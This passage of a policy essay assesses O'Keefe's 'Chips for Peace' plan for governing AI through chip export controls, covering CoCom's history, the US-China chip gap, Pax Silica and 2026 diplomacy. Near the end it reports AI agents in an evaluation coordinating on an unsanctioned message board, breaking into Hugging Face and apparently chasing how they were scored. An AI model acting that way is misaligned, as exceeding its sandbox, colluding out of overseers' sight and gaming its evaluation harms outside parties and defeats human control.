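**Growing lists.** CoCom was supposed to restrict only goods of military value, but civilian technology also strengthens an army. In 1976 a report for the US Defense Department argued for controlling both products and the know-how behind them. It even made a case for restricting computers in ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that they improved Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for acts such as the trial of a dissident and the invasion of Afghanistan.

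Domestic politics also encouraged strict controls. When trucks from a Soviet factory with Western equipment appeared in Afghanistan, American politicians were outraged, and officials became more cautious. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

O'Keefe wants the rules to cover only global catastrophic risks. CoCom also began with a narrow purpose, and AI has more civilian uses than most of the goods CoCom controlled.

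**Leaks.** The KGB had a directorate for acquiring Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worked on this. About sixty of them operated from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. A CIA official estimated in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

Western companies also sold to the Soviets willingly. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied advanced milling machines that helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. Members could also apply for exceptions, which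 numbered in the thousands each year in the 1970s. One American company got permission to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets aim their missiles better.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. Managers at one chemical plant had British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and make three turns counterclockwise. Chinese companies are much better at learning from the technology they obtain, so a similar amount of leakage would do more damage to chip controls.

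Cold War export controls caused quarrels between allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, complained that a friend had "deeply wounded" Britain. European governments told their companies to ignore the American ban and honour their contracts.

CoCom's members shared an enemy that threatened them directly, and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because a formal body would force these countries to choose sides.

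CoCom's worst disputes were with rich suppliers that lost sales. This is a serious problem for O'Keefe's plan, because its benefit sharing would compensate poorer countries for joining. His procedures for checking the stronger members might have helped in the pipeline dispute, but they wouldn't compensate suppliers for losing Chinese customers.

Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favorably, writing in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Girish Sastry also led the study of computing power that O'Keefe co-wrote. He and Galeev credit cooperation between the leading technological powers. They also say smuggled goods helped the Soviets less than they might have because Soviet agencies bid against one another for the same equipment. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete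 for the same IBM computer.

But they also call CoCom's results mixed and expect less from controls today. Their main practical lesson is that CoCom lost track of goods once they left the factory. A registry of AI chips would help with this, and O'Keefe's inspectors would need something like it.

It is hard to say how much CoCom slowed the Soviets. The Defense Department official in charge of export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 a decade later, and blamed Soviet acquisitions for the decline. These estimates differ even on the size of the lead. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably caused some delay. Even a delay of a few years could be valuable if safety researchers need no more than that.

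CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, shows the opposite danger, of admitting too many countries. It began in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and makes all decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. O'Keefe hopes for a wide membership, so his agreement would need voting rules that a single hostile member couldn't exploit.

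### Chips compared with enriched uranium

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology is a mistake because AI has far more uses, none of its ingredients is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, and its strategic value rises gradually.

O'Keefe concedes much of the point about uses. He would regulate only high-risk frontier systems and leave the rest to national law. This works well for safety rules, and it is close to what the AI Frontiers writers want. They prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for its members.

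The nuclear comparison works less well for export controls, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas a country that lost access to AI chips might fall behind in most of its industries. That makes expulsion a more frightening threat, but also harder to justify.

The critics overstate how easy uranium is to control. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp which found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own uranium centrifuges, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. Making advanced chips is much harder, as the industry's reliance on ASML's machines shows.

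The critics are more convincing about what happens after the chips leave the factory. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, and Lind and Mastanduno note that the chips can fit in a shoebox. A bomb always needs fissile material, whereas better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a model needs. Chinese companies may also learn to make the chips themselves. O'Keefe's proposals to secure model weights and control cloud computing would close some other routes around chip controls but wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

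Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. This difference matters less for O'Keefe's safety rules, which are about danger, because a model could become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon at a fairly definite point, even if its general usefulness rises smoothly.

The objection weakens the case for nonproliferation more. The AI Frontiers article suggests that openly available models a little behind the best may be good enough for most military and criminal purposes, in which case withholding the newest chips would achieve little. The computing needed to reach a given level of danger also falls as algorithms improve. If Chips for Peace covered only the most advanced systems of the day, it would stop covering older ones that were still dangerous. Covering every dangerous system would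 eventually mean controlling fairly ordinary computers, which O'Keefe wants to leave alone.

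## US leadership and timing, tested by events since 2024

Chips for Peace assumes that the United States and its allies control the supply of AI chips and that Washington will use this control to lead. Events since July 2024 bear on both assumptions and on when states might make such an agreement.

### The chip lead

According to O'Keefe's figures for 2024, the core states accounted for more than nine-tenths of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC's only major competitors were Samsung and Intel, and ASML had none in the most advanced lithography machines. In the podcast, he cited Japan to show how hard the lead is to copy. Japanese firms were good at making older lithography machines and helped develop the newer kind, but never managed to build one themselves. Even so, O'Keefe told Frazier he didn't want to call the lead "extremely stable".

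Two years later the lead is still very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, partly because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

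Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips, a third of the total, will contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 also found processors made by TSMC. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

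The difference also shows in the largest data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around its buildings, then worked out which chips Huawei had available to fill them. They put its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

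Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek, one of the best known, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's figures imply that this cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now and would use half of the 950DTs Huawei can make this year. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

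Huawei competes better at running models than at training them. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, assuming the 950DT costs $20,000. The two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a model. O'Keefe suggests giving poorer countries data centres for running models, and China could make the same offer once it has chips to spare.

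The comparison with Colossus 2 also makes export controls look more effective than they are. O'Keefe wants to keep dangerous systems out of non-members' hands, and a system's danger depends on what it can do, not on how large the largest American data centre is. If all the chips at Horinger worked on one training run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed (about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for an H100), they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days. That is the threshold for extra scrutiny that Belfield described in 2024. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's estimate, reaching it would take about 80 days. Huawei's less mature software would probably slow the run further, but the controls clearly can't keep China below that threshold.

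O'Keefe anticipated part of this problem, conceding that if China built an independent chip industry, his plan "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The threat of expulsion deters a state only if it can't buy chips elsewhere, and a self-sufficient China could supply any state that the members expelled. He left open whether membership should be limited to democracies, noting that China had shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe and that the Cold War had also required agreements across ideological lines.

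Huawei is far from able to supply other countries with chips on a large scale, so the members could still leave China out if chips were the only concern. But Chinese models could undermine the agreement sooner than Chinese chips. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have been taking customers from American companies. A country that lost access to American models could use Chinese ones instead. If those models became dangerous, the members would need China's cooperation long before China could make all its own chips.

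If China joined, it would have little to fear from a cutoff because it has its own chips and developers. The agreement would therefore have to rely on mutual inspection and a shared fear of catastrophe.

### What Washington has done with it

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to the global export controls O'Keefe had in mind. The Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. O'Keefe's plan would also divide countries by their access to chips and could cause similar resentment, though any state that accepted the commitments could join the favoured group.

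In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That volume is hypothetical, but the estimate shows that American policy could shrink the US lead much faster than Huawei can. The US also missed a chance to bargain. O'Keefe's plan would have required China to accept safety rules in exchange for the chips, but Trump asked for a share of the revenue instead.

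The administration has built its own coalition, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The members overlap heavily with O'Keefe's core states. But the declaration is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds that it introduces no new semiconductor policies.

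Pax Silica moves away from the safety regulation that Chips for Peace proposes. Its founding text calls for "trustworthy systems" but doesn't mention catastrophic risks or model testing (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). At a summit in June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a second statement favouring growth over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

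The Trump administration has backed some safety measures. Earlier that June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government review new models for security risks before release. This review resembles the testing O'Keefe would start with, except that it is voluntary. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), Helberg also said that the administration was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that it had not decided how to proceed and was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies. O'Keefe doesn't want a world regulator either, but he wants common standards and an international body that inspects members.

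Pax Silica offers benefits mostly through trade and investment. The founding declaration includes a promise to "endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners, and the June statement adds joint research, data centres and wider access to computing power. But no member is required to fund anything, and the texts reserve nothing for countries that would otherwise gain little. Countries with minerals, capital or factories can trade for American technology, but many of the poorer states that O'Keefe wants to help have nothing to trade for it.

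Nonproliferation is the closest match. The founding declaration calls for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", and the initiative encourages members to coordinate their export controls. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further in the San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it sets up five working groups and defines the technologies that members should protect against illicit transfer, including software and production know-how. The declaration creates no legal obligations. Neither the Netherlands, home to ASML, nor Taiwan, home to TSMC, signed it, although the two companies are the most important chokepoints in the supply chain.

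Pax Silica also has a different purpose from O'Keefe's proposal. O'Keefe would restrict exports to stop non-members from building dangerous systems, and a state could regain access by accepting the rules. Pax Silica restricts technology to protect its members' economic and military position, so a rival can't gain entry by making its models safer.

The State Department has drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they can't also join China's AI framework, according to a Reuters report described in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." American officials were alarmed that Kazakhstan, which has minerals needed for advanced chips, had joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether its text would change first.

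China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. O'Keefe proposed to compete with Chinese aid by making a more generous offer, and wanted membership open to most states that accept the commitments. Under the draft letter, a country could adopt every safety standard O'Keefe might ask for and still have to leave Pax Silica because it belonged to China's organisation. The policy is also easy for Beijing to criticise. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

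Trump restated the American position on 19 November 2026, after a series of serious AI incidents. He told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The United States is therefore organising the coalition that O'Keefe wanted while rejecting the commitment that he considers the main idea. A later president could add safety standards to Pax Silica, and its existing working groups and contacts would make that easier, but its members joined on the understanding that regulation would be light.

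### When states might agree

O'Keefe gives no date for the agreement, but he seems to want states to prepare now, act as the evidence of danger grows, and reach agreement while the core states still control the chips. In the essay he sees enough cause for concern "to begin thinking about" policies that governments could adopt if further evidence confirmed the danger. In the podcast he described the risks as mostly theoretical in 2024, and wanted governments to get better at measuring what models can do. He hoped that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would later bring "significant urgency and consensus", though he was not especially optimistic. He also presents the chip lead as an opportunity, and that opportunity could pass.

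The drawback of this approach is that the core states may lose some leverage with each year spent waiting for evidence. Epoch AI's projections suggest that they have until about 2030 before Chinese production seriously threatens their position, unless they sell chips to China. That is a short time to build an inspection system. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop, which is a reason to start the technical work well before governments are ready to sign an agreement.

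Wasil emphasises that states must agree about the danger before they can create an institution like the IAEA. If he is right, the most useful work now is to gather evidence and persuade governments. MacAskill puts more weight on the possibility that political sentiment will shift suddenly, after which governments might accept plans that look unrealistic today. Preparing for such a shift would also require having a detailed draft ready. O'Keefe's hope that evidence will bring consensus is closer to Wasil's view, but his essay leaves too much open to serve as that draft.

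Much of the evidence O'Keefe was waiting for arrived in 2026. In the podcast he had said that general-purpose AI agents were a hypothesised direction for the technology and did not yet exist in any significant sense. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

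The UK AI Security Institute published further evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was easier in some ways because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

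The break-in is a real case of the loss of control that worried O'Keefe, and the British test is the sort of demonstration he hoped would create urgency. Neither was a global catastrophe, and breaking into a company's network is far less serious than a biological attack that causes mass deaths. A government that wanted to delay could still argue that the worst risks were unproven, but it could no longer call them purely theoretical.

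Governments responded to the year's events mostly with talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

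An incident channel is useful because an attack by runaway agents could look like an attack by a foreign government. But neither the US nor China has agreed to test its models, admit inspectors or accept limits on training. O'Keefe would have the allies agree among themselves first and perhaps bring in China later. Washington is instead discussing guardrails with China while urging its allies to regulate less.

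Britain's proposal contains more of what O'Keefe wants. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks could develop into the testing and inspections that O'Keefe proposes, and disclosure would help regulators learn what developers are doing.

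The announced outline has no chip controls and no penalty for states that break their promises. "Beneficial use" is much vaguer than an obligation to fund AI access for poorer countries. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so even the compact's sponsor would start without the domestic regulation that O'Keefe puts first. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and South Africa. But it works by consensus, so an American government opposed to robust regulation could block the compact or insist on weaker terms.
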